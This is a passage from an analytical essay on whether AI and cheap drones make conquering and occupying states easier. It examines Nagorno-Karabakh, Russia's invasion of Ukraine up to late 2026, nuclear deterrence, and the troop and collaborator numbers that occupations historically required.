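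Swarms would make surprise more valuable, because a large enough first salvo could destroy air defences, parked aircraft and command posts in minutes. Cheap drones are already a problem for rich armed forces as well as poor ones. A paper by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites the recent difficulties that Iran's drones caused American and Gulf militaries. But to take territory, an attacker would still have to send soldiers or ground robots to the capital, and any defenders who survived the first salvo could attack them on the way.

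### Nagorno-Karabakh

The strongest recent evidence that AI and drones favour the attacker is Azerbaijan's conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenian forces had held this mountainous region and seven surrounding districts since the early 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 and won in 44 days, recapturing much of the surrounding land and about a third of Karabakh. A ceasefire brokered by Russia required Armenian forces to hand over the districts they still held.

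Azerbaijan flew Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which carry small guided bombs, and Israeli Harops, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. It also converted old An-2 biplanes to fly without pilots and sent them over the front as bait. Armenian crews who fired at the biplanes or switched on their radars gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed many of their air-defence systems. The drones could then attack tanks and artillery with little interference. Analysts who counted wrecks in photographs and videos found that the Armenian side had lost more than 200 tanks, several times as many as Azerbaijan.

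This partly answers Fearon's question about why surveillance would help an advance. The Armenian positions had hardly moved in 26 years, so Azerbaijan could map them before the war, whereas the defenders had to find an attacker that was choosing its own routes. Defenders who stay in known positions lose much of the advantage of cover.

The deaths were much less lopsided than the tank losses. About 3,800 soldiers died on the Armenian side and 2,900 on Azerbaijan's, a ratio of 1.3 to one. Even with drones, the attacker lost many soldiers. Azerbaijan also had about three times Armenia's population and military budget, and it faced air defences that were mostly decades-old Soviet designs. The decisive battle, for the hilltop town of Shusha, was won largely by infantry who climbed through forested mountains with light weapons, an example of the skilled use of cover that Biddle describes. The war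 offers little evidence about AI because people controlled most of the drones.

The British researcher Jack Watling, quoted by Davis, concluded from the same war that an attacker must first get enough troops to the objective and then keep them alive there, within reach of the same kinds of sensors and weapons. Azerbaijan rarely faced the second problem because the Armenians had few comparable drones.

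On 19 September 2023, Azerbaijan attacked what remained of Armenian-held Karabakh, and the local authorities surrendered after about 24 hours. Around 200 soldiers died on each side. Politics explains this result better than drones do. Azerbaijan had blocked the only road to Armenia for nine months, the Armenian government did not send its army, and some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers did not resist. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled within days, so Azerbaijan did not have to govern them. Karabakh was not a recognised state, but its end counts as a state death under Lemke's wider definition, which does not require recognition.

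### Small leads and large ones

Fearon cites Azerbaijan as an example of what a state can gain by adopting new technology early. He expects the first states to use AI well in battle to have similar opportunities, mostly to seize or hold marginal territory, and considers this nothing very new in military history. His most worrying example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by using AI-guided targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific. Chinese missiles already threaten those forces, and he proposes dispersing, hiding and moving them, much as nuclear powers do to protect their missiles.

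Under the square law, an enemy can easily cancel a small lead in quality with greater numbers. If one side's drones are 20 per cent more effective, the other can restore equality with about 10 per cent more drones. Even doubling a weapon's effectiveness offsets a numerical disadvantage of just 41 per cent. The leader also has to maintain its advantage while the enemy copies what it sees. Azerbaijan bought the drones that gave it an advantage in 2020 from Turkey and Israel, and Armenia could also have bought drones abroad.

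A lead in production would be much harder to match. If AI made one country's weapons twice as effective and let its factories produce three times as many for the same money, its strength by the square law would be 2 × 3², or 18 times its rival's. Most of that advantage would come from the factories. Fearon similarly suspects that the most important military effect of AI will be to make some country's arms industry radically more efficient, and warns that this requires political and organisational changes as well as clever designs.

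A lead of that size could overcome most of the defender's advantages described here. If the attacker can lose ten robots for every one it destroys and still have plenty left, it can cross open ground despite the losses. The attacker would still be limited by how many machines can usefully fight at one point, but it could keep replacing them until the defender ran out of machines.

No country has yet shown a large military lead in AI. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by staff at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, identified no AI breakthrough by November 2025 that could undermine American military superiority. It warns that a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret, and that large weapons programmes are too slow to respond. The first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines, for example, will take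 about 11 years to build. Drones are much quicker to replace, so a threatened country has a better chance of catching up if it can still find a supplier. Armenia's potential suppliers in 2020 included several countries with competing arms industries. But if the attacker were the one state with a large lead in AI, its victims could not buy equally good weapons from anyone.

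## What does Russia's invasion of Ukraine show about conquest today?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022, is the clearest attempt this century to conquer a large country, so it is the best recent test of whether such conquest is still possible. Both countries build drones by the million, and after almost five years neither has won. In Nagorno-Karabakh, by contrast, a richer attacker with better drones won in 44 days.

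### Kyiv and after

In February 2022, Russia already held Crimea and part of the Donbas, about 7 per cent of Ukraine. It expected to bring down the government in Kyiv within days. Jack Watling and three colleagues studied the Russian plans later that year and found that Russia had planned a ten-day invasion and annexation by August. North of Kyiv, Russian forces outnumbered Ukrainian forces by about 12 to one.

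Russian helicopters landed paratroopers to seize Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, so that transport planes could bring in many more. Ukrainian artillery and counterattacks made the runway unusable, and the planes never came. The armoured columns that were supposed to join the paratroopers got jammed on a few roads, ran short of fuel and lost vehicles to ambushes. By early April Russia had pulled out of the north.

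The first weeks of the invasion were the closest Russia has come to destroying the Ukrainian state, and small drones had little to do with its failure. Russian commanders had split their army among several fronts, told many units about the war only at the last moment, and expected the population to give in. Better software might have reduced the traffic jams, but it isn't clear that it would have corrected Putin's belief that Ukrainians would hardly fight.

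Putin's information was apparently still poor in 2026. Dunya News' *Russia unlikely to weigh deal to end Ukraine war until spring* (2026) quotes CIA director John Ratcliffe as saying that Putin had been getting "rosier assessments" than American intelligence supported. According to Meduza's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe doubts Putin will seek a diplomatic settlement* (2026), Ratcliffe flew to Moscow in August to correct them, but Putin chose not to meet him.

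The invasion went much better for Russia in the south, where its troops crossed intact bridges from Crimea and took the city of Kherson within about a week. Russia held roughly 27 per cent of Ukraine at its peak in March 2022. It now holds 19 per cent, according to ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026), a Slovak report on an analysis by the news agency AFP. That is 12 percentage points more than before the invasion, a gain of about 72,000 square kilometres, which is slightly larger than the Republic of Ireland. Russia took most of that land in the first weeks, before either army had many small attack drones.

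In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held line near Kharkiv and recovered about 9,000 square kilometres in under two weeks. In November Russia abandoned the west bank of the Dnipro, including Kherson, because Ukrainian rockets had damaged the bridges that supplied its troops there. Ukraine's next big offensive, in the summer of 2023, ran into deep minefields and recovered only a few hundred square kilometres. From that autumn Russia advanced again, slowly and with heavy losses.

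The table summarizes the war by phase. The territorial figures for 2026 come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front daily. The casualty figures are Ukraine's count of Russian soldiers killed or wounded.

| Phase | Territory | Russian casualties per month, by Ukraine's count |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2022 | Russian share rises from about 7% to 27% | About 10,000 (average for 2022) |
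| April–December 2022 | Russian share falls to about 18% | About 10,000 (average for 2022) |
| 2023 | Little net change | About 21,000 |
| 2024–25 | Russia gains hundreds of km² a month | About 35,000 |
| January–September 2026 | Russia gains 145 km² in all | Over 40,000 from July |
| October 2026 | Russia loses 27 km² | 54,400 |
| November 2026 | Russia gains just under 20 km² | 68,104 |

### The reversal of autumn 2026

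October 2026 was the second month in a row in which Russia lost more ground than it took. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which carries findings from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), reported that Russia gained 140 square kilometres and lost 167. Russia lost ground even in Donetsk, the region it most wants. ISW found a small net Russian gain for November. Grenada Chronicle's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, reported that gain alongside Ukraine's record count of Russian casualties.

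Russia took or consolidated 196 square kilometres that month, according to *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (Saillofest, 2026). By Ukraine's figures, Russia suffered about 350 casualties for each square kilometre. Russian soldiers had already infiltrated more than a third of this ground, so much of the effort went into securing old gains. Counting only the net gain, the figure was more than 3,400 casualties per square kilometre.

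Ukraine's recoveries came mainly from two operations. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian forces have reclaimed over 1,200 square kilometers in 2026* (2026) describes Operation Whale, in which airborne troops regained 875 square kilometres over nine months, and Operation Vivaldi, which retook 277 square kilometres near Lyman. Vivaldi also removed a bulge in the front from which Russia had planned to encircle Sloviansk and the other fortified cities of the Donbas.

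Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, estimates an 80 to 95 per cent chance that the Russian offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. The newsletter also gives evidence against this judgement. In the last week of November, Russia gained 7.3 square kilometres on two of its most important lines of attack, more than twice its recent weekly average. Ukraine gained nothing that week, and the ground was starting to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to move.

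### Why the trackers disagree

The Black Bird Group, a Finnish team of analysts, measured a Russian net loss of 88 square kilometres in November, as Костенко reported in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026). ISW found a Russian gain of almost 20. The two estimates differ by about 108 square kilometres, which is equivalent to a strip 90 metres wide along a front of some 1,200 kilometres.

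No clear line separates the armies. In many places a few Russian soldiers hide in cellars behind Ukrainian positions, and each tracker has to decide whether those soldiers control the ground around them. ISW counts infiltrated areas separately, and including them raises its figure for Russia's net loss of territory in October from 27 to 76 square kilometres. Trackers also use different evidence. Some wait for a video or photograph they can match to a place, which may appear weeks after the event, while Jomini of the West uses Ukrainian military data.

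The ISW and Black Bird Group figures look more alike over three months. ISW found a net Russian loss of up to 175 square kilometres in September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin claims Russia seized 1,301 square kilometers in September* (2026). That brings its net loss for September to November to at most about 180 square kilometres. The Black Bird Group's total for the same months is 257 square kilometres.

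Putin claimed that Russia captured 6,500 square kilometres in 2026, about 45 times the 145 that ISW found over nine months, according to УНН's *Путин заявил о захвате 6500 кв. км Украины* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometres during the year and that Ukraine had regained over 1,200. That net Russian gain of about 500 is larger than ISW's figure, and a general has little reason to overstate his losses. But Drapatyi also said that Ukraine had regained more in 2026 than in all earlier years of the invasion combined, which can't be right because the Kharkiv offensive alone recovered several times as much.

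Casualty figures are even less certain, because each side hides its own and has reason to inflate the enemy's. The Ukrainian news site h.ua reports that Ratcliffe put Russian casualties at 1.5 million, including 700,000 dead, and said they were six to eight times Ukraine's. Drapatyi claims a ratio of 15 to one, according to *Russia Will Lose the War, Ukraine's Top General Says*, an article by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research institute, estimated 1.2 million Russian casualties and 500,000 to 600,000 Ukrainian ones, a ratio of just over two to one.

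Which side can keep fighting longer depends heavily on the true ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses. Russia has more than four times as many people as the part of Ukraine that Kyiv controls. If nothing else changed, Ukraine would run out of soldiers first at a ratio of two to one, and Russia would at six to one or more.

### How long would the rest of Ukraine take?

About 489,000 of Ukraine's roughly 603,500 square kilometres are outside Russian control. If Russia kept taking 1,700 square kilometres a year and Ukraine won nothing back, it would need about 290 years to take the rest. If the land Ukraine retakes is subtracted from Russia's gains, it would need almost 1,000 years. Even at the pace of 2025, when Ukraine lost about 3,400 square kilometres by its own count, Russia would need about 144 years.

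Moscow now demands much less land, about 5,200 square kilometres of the Donbas that it doesn't yet hold. At its 2026 rate of advance, Russia could take that much in about three years if all its gains were there. But the area includes Ukraine's best-defended cities. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that taking the town of Dobropillia and then attacking Kramatorsk from the west would take years, if Russia could do it at all, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

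If an army collapsed, these calculations would no longer hold. An army can lose men for years while the front barely moves, because it fills each gap from its reserves. Once the reserves run out, one breach can force the artillery and drone crews behind it to flee, which exposes the units on either side. The front in France moved little from late 1914 to early 1918, but the war was over by that November. Near Kharkiv in 2022, Ukraine retook more ground in two weeks than Russia would take in five years at its 2026 rate. In Syria, where the front lines had hardly shifted since 2020, rebels took the capital in under two weeks in 2024.

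It is hard to tell which army is closer to breaking. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites the economist Janis Kluge's estimate that Russia recruited about 29,000 soldiers a month in the first nine months of 2026. Ukraine counted 68,104 Russian casualties in November. If half of them eventually return to duty, Russia permanently lost about 34,000 soldiers that month, about 5,000 more than it recruits. If two-thirds return, its army is still growing by about 6,000 a month. The lower rate of return is more likely because Ukraine's count is meant to cover only the dead and seriously wounded. Putin could also call up reservists, as he did after the defeat near Kharkiv, but 57 per cent of Russians polled by Russia's Levada Center in October said they feared a general mobilisation.

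Ukraine is short of infantry, and in late November the European Union had not yet approved a loan on which Ukraine's 2027 budget depends. Russia is also trying to force a surrender from the air. In early December it struck bridges across the Dnipro in Kyiv, cutting off the two halves of the city from each other for hours. Zelensky said Russia had launched 1,960 drones at Ukrainian cities in a week. Ukraine says it stops 83 per cent of such drones; at that rate, more than 300 would have got through. American intelligence still expects Ukraine to hold its positions over the coming months.

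### How drones stop an advance

Drones now make it very dangerous for an attacker to do what breakthroughs have usually required, which is to gather many vehicles in one place and drive them forward together. The process works roughly like this:

1. Small quadcopters hover over the front day and night, and larger winged drones watch the roads behind it.
2. An observer who sees a vehicle marks it on a digital map that nearby units share.
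3. Artillery fires at it, or pilots wearing video goggles send small attack drones, often several in turn because most of them miss.
4. Other drones go after the survivors, and heavier ones drop mines on the road for the next vehicle.

By late 2025, this had made vehicles unlikely to survive for long within about 15 to 20 kilometres of the front on either side. Jamming helps, but both armies now also fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which no jammer can block. Soldiers often walk the last stretch to their positions, and drones or small ground robots bring them food and ammunition. Ratcliffe's figures imply that almost half of all Russian casualties died, whereas in most modern wars the wounded greatly outnumber the dead. One reason could be that the wounded sometimes wait days for evacuation.

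Watling and his colleague Nick Reynolds estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's equipment losses. Ukrainian officials have since claimed that drones cause more than 80 per cent of all Russian losses. Mines and artillery remain important, partly because they make enemy forces stop or spread out where drones can reach them.

Russia adapted by sending groups of two or three soldiers on foot through the gaps between Ukrainian positions. They hide, wait for others to join them, and then attack from inside the Ukrainian lines. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, says that this succeeds only where Russia can keep up an almost continuous flow of men. A rough model shows why. If *n* groups of three set out each day, a share *a* of them arrive, and the defenders kill or capture a share *d* of those inside each day, the number of infiltrators settles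 at about

**3na ÷ d**

Suppose ten groups of three soldiers set out each day, 40 per cent arrive, and the defenders remove 20 per cent of those inside each day. The number inside will settle at about 60, perhaps enough to take a village. If better detection halves the share who arrive and doubles the share removed each day, the number inside falls to 15. If Russia can also send only six groups a day, the number falls to nine. Something like this seems to have happened in autumn 2026. Mashovets says that Ukraine has become better at finding infiltrators while the Russian forces have dwindled, and around Dobropillia, Russia's average number of attacks fell from 30 a day in October to 17 in November.

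Ukraine's gains in 2026 show that drones haven't made attacking impossible. The Ukrainian corps that led an attack near Lyman says the attackers used stealthy infantry and ground robots, and inflicted such losses on Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, that Russia withdrew it from the area. UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground* reports that troops in another operation approached through 15 kilometres of underground passages. Both methods fit Biddle's argument that skilful troops can survive weapons that would destroy careless ones. But the gains were slow, with Operation Whale averaging about 100 square kilometres a month.

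### How much of this is AI?

The war has involved very little AI, at least in the attack drones themselves. Human pilots steer nearly all of them, and Watling and Reynolds found that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's failed to reach their target. Many fail in the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain cuts the radio link.

AI guidance can steer the drone through that last stretch without the link. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software that recognises the image flies the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If the share rose from 15 to 75 per cent, an army would get five times as many hits from the same number of drones.

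In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it made that year. In 2025 the software company Auterion agreed to supply another 33,000 guidance kits, enough for less than 1 per cent of the roughly 4 million drones Ukraine planned to build that year. The share of drones with AI guidance has probably risen since, but neither army publishes it. AI is more common behind the front, where it helps analysts search drone video for hidden vehicles.

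The war therefore provides good evidence about cheap drones with human pilots but little about autonomous ones. If nearly every drone hit its target, the deadly zone would become harder to cross, which would help whichever side was holding its position. But an attacker with many more such drones than the defender could use them to kill the defender's drone crews and then move its vehicles forward.

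### Nuclear weapons as the invader's shield

In the inequality in the first section, nuclear weapons prevent conquest because the victim can retaliate. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, because it gave up the Soviet ones on its soil in the 1990s. Russia's nuclear weapons, however, protected it from direct American intervention. On the first day of the war, Putin warned anyone who interfered of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history", and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a higher alert. President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops or shooting down Russian aircraft over Ukraine because he thought a direct clash with Russia would lead to a third world war.

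In 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, out of Kuwait. In the inequality, Russia's nuclear arsenal reduced *S*, the punishment that other states could inflict, and raised *p*, Russia's chance of winning, because Ukraine had to fight alone. Strategists call the wider problem the stability-instability paradox. If both sides fear nuclear war enough to avoid a major war, one of them may feel safer starting a smaller one.

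The United States might have stayed out of the war even without the fear of escalation, since it had no treaty obligation to Ukraine and had just left Afghanistan after 20 years of war. But it fought for Kuwait in 1991 and joined NATO's bombing of Serbia on behalf of the Kosovo Albanians in 1999, without a treaty obligation to either. Fear of escalation also shaped the help Ukraine did get. Its allies hesitated for most of a year before promising modern tanks, and the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia until November 2024.

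Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop other countries from arming Ukraine or make Ukraine give in. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons in 2025, and by late 2026 Ukraine was hitting targets in Moscow and St Petersburg. Russia did not respond to any of this with a nuclear weapon. That fits Fearon's auction of risk, in which the side with more at stake can hold out longer. Deterrence also worked against Russia, which did not bomb the Polish roads and railways that carried weapons to Ukraine.

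Jared Kushner, one of Trump's negotiators in the peace talks, said on 22 November that the United States would consider a guarantee for Ukraine like NATO's Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Such a guarantee would extend American nuclear deterrence to Ukraine, if Moscow believed it. Russia calls even "quasi-NATO membership" unacceptable, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026), and also rejects foreign troops in Ukraine.

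The last major round of talks was in November. On 2 December, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio privately told NATO ministers that Russia was not serious about negotiating, and two days later Ukraine and its allies called on Moscow to set a date, according to h.ua. On 5 December, Ratcliffe said Putin was unlikely to consider a settlement before spring because he had promised that Ukraine would fall this winter.

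### A war without a clear technological leader

Neither side has had a large technological lead for long. Russia had more aircraft, missiles and artillery at the start, and Ukraine was quicker to use small drones in large numbers. Each side then copied what worked for the other. Russia was the first to make wide use of drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, and Ukraine was making its own within months. This is consistent with Fearon's guess that AI will favour defence once more than one state has it, but the war doesn't show what would happen if only one state had it.

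In February 2026, SpaceX blocked Starlink terminals that Russian units had been using without permission to communicate and control drones. Ukrainian counterattacks in the south sped up soon afterwards, though other factors may have contributed, since Operation Whale had already begun in January. Still, Russian forces seem to have become noticeably easier to push back after losing one commercial service, and a country far ahead in AI might be able to disrupt much more than that.

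Ukraine also had an unusual amount of help. Its supporters had committed more than 250 billion euros by the end of 2025, and American satellites and intelligence helped it find targets. Without this help, Ukraine might have run out of shells, air-defence missiles or money in the first year. Ukraine's size also mattered. In 2022, Russian troops advanced well over 100 kilometres in several places, far enough to cross the whole of Kuwait, without reaching anything the state could not survive losing.

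## How many soldiers and local collaborators does an occupation need?

If Russian columns had reached Kyiv in 2022, Russia would have had to hold a country of about 40 million people with an invasion force of at most 190,000, or fewer than five soldiers for every thousand Ukrainians. Russian planners evidently expected local help. Watling and his colleagues found that Russia's security services had sorted Ukrainians into four groups: leaders to kill, likely resisters to suppress or recruit, the apathetic, and people ready to collaborate.

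An occupier has to do much of what a government does while some of the population tries to stop it. It must find the people attacking it, guard roads and offices, keep water, power and hospitals running, and collect taxes. All of this goes into *H*, the cost of holding the prize in the first section's inequality. Keeping one sentry on a bridge day and night takes four people, each working 42 hours a week. Four sentries at each of 5,000 bridges, power stations and town halls would take 80,000 people, not counting those needed to look for resisters.

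### The rule of 20 per thousand

Planners usually express the requirement as a force ratio, the number of troops and police per thousand inhabitants. The best-known figures come from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995), in which a RAND analyst argues that the size of the population matters much more than the number of guerrillas. Guerrillas can avoid an army in the jungle, but they need food, shelter and silence from villagers, so the occupier has to protect and control the villagers where they live.

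The United States has two or three police officers and staff per thousand people in ordinary times. India used 5.7 troops and police per thousand against Sikh militants in Punjab, and Britain used about 20 per thousand in both Malaya in the early 1950s and Northern Ireland. The two British cases led to the rule of thumb that an occupation needs 20 per thousand. By that rule, an invader would need 800,000 people to occupy a country of 40 million, unless machines could do some of their work.

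Keeping 800,000 soldiers abroad would take a much larger army, because soldiers need time at home to rest and retrain. By Quinlivan's figures, an army that keeps a fifth of its troops abroad on six-month tours can give each soldier two years between tours. That schedule would require an army of 4 million, about three times the size of the active American armed forces. Quinlivan concluded that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilise.

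That conclusion assumes that outsiders supply most of the force, but in Malaya most of it was local. Of roughly 111,000 full-time troops and police, about 71,000 were police and special constables, most of them local, and a part-time Home Guard added up to 210,000 more. At Malaya's proportions, an occupier that needed 800,000 full-time personnel for a country of 40 million would send about 290,000 soldiers and recruit the other 510,000 locally. But Britain already governed Malaya and had a police force there to expand. An invader would have to win over the defeated state's police or build a new force.

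The threshold has weak support. Quinlivan presented the cases as suggestive, and McGrath, in *Troop Density*, a US Army study of seven operations, found that the figure of 20 rested on questionable assumptions. In 2011, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman compared the size of the government's or occupier's force, relative to the population, with the outcome in 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Larger forces did somewhat better, but the success rate did not jump at 20 per thousand or at any other ratio.

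Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, likewise reports that studies generally associate more manpower with success. Analysts working for the American military estimated a 50 per cent chance of success with 16 personnel per thousand inhabitants and a 75 per cent chance with 40. In a country of 40 million, going from the lower ratio to the higher would take another 960,000 people. All such estimates may understate what troops achieve, because governments tend to send more of them to the hardest wars.

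The Dupuy Institute, an American research group, compared the number of troops with the number of insurgents instead. In its 83 cases, the side fighting the insurgency nearly always won if it had more than ten people for each insurgent. An invader would have trouble planning with this ratio, because nobody can count the resisters before the invasion creates them. Insurgents also desert a losing cause, so a high ratio may be a result of winning as well as a cause of it.

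### Similar numbers, opposite results

The table compares foreign troop levels in five countries. The ratios for Afghanistan in 2011 and for Germany, Japan and France are rough calculations from troop and population totals.

| Country | Foreign troops per thousand inhabitants | Who did most of the local governing |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, American zone | About 100 in mid-1945; a 2.2 per thousand constabulary from 1946 | German officials under American supervision |
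| Japan, 1945 | About 6 | The existing Japanese ministries and police |
| France, spring 1942 | At least 1 | The French government and police |
| Iraq, October 2003 | 6 | An American-led authority, after dissolving the army |
| Afghanistan | 0.5 in October 2003; about 4 to 5 in 2011 | A new Afghan government and local strongmen |

The French ratio is a minimum. It uses a figure of 40,000 German troops, which the history forum thread *Were there really only 40,000 German troops in France in Spring 1942?* (2021) argues counts only units assigned to occupation duty and leaves out combat troops, sailors, airmen and German police. Even several times as many troops would have been a small force for 40 million people, and Germany could also call on roughly 100,000 French police.

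Japan and Iraq had almost the same ratio of foreign troops to inhabitants, but the Americans met hardly any violence in Japan and faced an insurgency in Iraq within months. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003), which gives the Iraqi figure, still reported in October of that year that most of the country was at peace. Before the invasion, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, had said that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called the estimate "wildly off the mark". Iraq had about 25 million people, so the rule of 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants would have required 500,000.

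Far fewer troops could patrol than the ratio suggests. One estimate from 2003 put 133,000 Americans in Iraq, with no more than 28,000 on patrol at any one time, or about one per thousand Iraqis. But the shortage of troops is only one explanation for the insurgency. *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle* (Byman 2008) lists the hasty purge of members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party among others. In Japan, the Americans kept the emperor and most of the bureaucracy, and barred only about 200,000 people from public office. In Iraq, they dismissed senior officials and disbanded the army within weeks, which left several hundred thousand trained men unpaid and deprived the occupiers of their help.

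Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, looked for broader reasons in 24 completed occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed, judged by whether they secured the occupier's interests for the long term at a reasonable cost. Edelstein argues that success takes years, and that three conditions make people more willing to put up with foreign rule for that long:

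- They need the occupier's help to rebuild after a devastating war.
- They and the occupier fear the same outside enemy.
- They believe the occupier's promise to leave.

A shared enemy is the factor most clearly linked to success. In seven occupations, occupier and occupied feared the same outside power. Six of these succeeded, and the seventh, in South Korea, partly did. Only one of the other 17 succeeded. But all seven came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when the United States was also unusually rich and determined to stay, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

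A conqueror would start in a worse position than most of the occupiers in Edelstein's study, which included only those that intended to leave. A state that intends to keep the country cannot credibly promise to leave, and its new subjects will probably see it as the enemy they need protection from. It also cannot simply rely on a bigger garrison. According to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, a notice of Edelstein's later book, success requires a massive commitment, but large occupations provoke nationalist resistance.

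The study also leaves out the Soviet Union's domination of eastern Europe, which lasted four decades and worked mostly through local communist parties, police and informers. The Soviet army stayed nearby and invaded when a local government lost control or strayed too far from Soviet policy, as in Hungary in 1956. Much of Soviet control depended on knowing what people were doing.

### Why an occupier needs informers

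Resisters look like everyone else. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, calls this the identification problem and argues that it explains how weak groups survive against much stronger armies. In Vietnam, the stronger army had plenty of firepower but seldom knew where to use it. By a CIA estimate, fewer than 1 per cent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations there between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents.

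An occupier that can't identify resisters may punish people who live nearby. In 1944, the Germans in occupied Greece announced that after an act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless the saboteurs were arrested within 48 hours or the villagers were proven to have actively discouraged sabotage. The aim was to make people inform on the resistance or restrain it themselves. Kalyvas argues that such reprisals usually backfire, because people who may die whatever they do have little reason to obey. In occupied Poland, joining the resistance could even make a person safer. People who trusted in their innocence took fewer precautions, while resistance members often had better false papers, rehearsed answers for the police and friends who could bribe an official.

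A simple calculation, which is not from Kalyvas, shows how random punishment can enlarge a resistance movement. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in a district belong to it, and every ten wrongful arrests drive one more person to join. If a share *a* of those arrested are really resisters, the arrests shrink the movement only if

**a > 0.1 × (1 − a)**

If every ten wrongful arrests create one new resister, more than 9 per cent of arrests must be correct for the resistance to shrink. Where 1 per cent of the population resists, arresting 1,000 people at random would remove about 10 resisters and create 99. If informers made half the arrests correct, the same number of arrests would remove 500 resisters and create 50. The required accuracy rises with public anger. If every wrongful arrest created one new resister, more than half the arrests would have to be correct.

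People sometimes falsely denounce neighbours to settle a quarrel or get rid of a rival, and an occupier can't check every story. Kalyvas argues that punishment still deters resistance if people believe that those who don't resist will be left alone. Local agents help maintain that belief because they can recognise the most obvious lies, which a newly arrived foreign officer who doesn't speak the language usually can't do.

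The same theory explains why an occupier cannot rely on informers alone. If the resistance returns to a village at night, it may kill anyone who has informed. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, Germany had fewer than 1,700 men to secure more than 1,500 villages across an area the size of Bulgaria, and assigned only 300 of those men to hunt partisans. It could raid a village but could not protect anyone who helped it there. More troops make it safer for people to talk, so the occupier gets more information, which may be one reason larger forces tend to do better.

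Iraq in 2007 offers some evidence that troops and local allies work best together. The United States sent about 30,000 extra soldiers, while many Sunni tribesmen and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda. American commanders eventually paid about 100,000 of these men roughly $300 a month each, or about $360 million a year in total, a tiny part of the war's cost. The recruits knew who the insurgents were because some had fought beside them. Violence fell sharply, and Biddle, Friedman and Jacob Shapiro later concluded that neither the reinforcements nor the change of sides would have achieved this alone.

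Brutality may not always backfire. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* reviews studies with mixed results, some of which find that indiscriminate violence forces civilians to comply or separates them from rebels. Kalyvas also makes an exception when one side is vastly stronger, because the victims then have nobody to turn to for protection. A conqueror that faced no serious armed rival and cared little about foreign opinion might therefore need fewer informers than a democracy fighting an insurgency.

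### What collaborators can refuse

Collaborators rarely have to believe in the occupier's cause. Court records from the Milice, the French militia that fought the resistance, suggest that only about 5 per cent of its members joined out of conviction. Between a quarter and a third signed up to avoid forced labour in Germany. Kalyvas gives many other examples of people siding with whoever controlled their village, then changing sides when control changed.

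This makes collaborators easier to recruit than one would expect from a conquered people's feelings, but also unreliable. In Afghanistan, the foreign coalition helped build an army and police force that nominally had about 300,000 members, but many of them existed only on the payroll. When the Americans began their final withdrawal in 2021, soldiers and governors across the country made deals with the Taliban or went home. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the last American troops had left.

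Even a dependable local government has its own interests. In 2008, the Iraqi government that had grown out of the American occupation insisted on a date for American troops to leave, and Washington agreed to withdraw them by the end of 2011. Such interests can also benefit the occupier. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, France's wartime leaders expected Britain to surrender in 1941 and gave Germany far more money and labour than the armistice required, hoping for a better place in a German Europe. But when Germany demanded hundreds of thousands of workers in 1943, many young men fled to the countryside and some joined the resistance.

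Denmark set firmer limits on its cooperation with Germany. Its government stayed in office after the German invasion of 1940 and kept its own police and courts, so a small German staff could supervise a country of about 4 million people. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, Germany demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for saboteurs. The Danish government refused and stopped functioning, and Germany imposed martial law.

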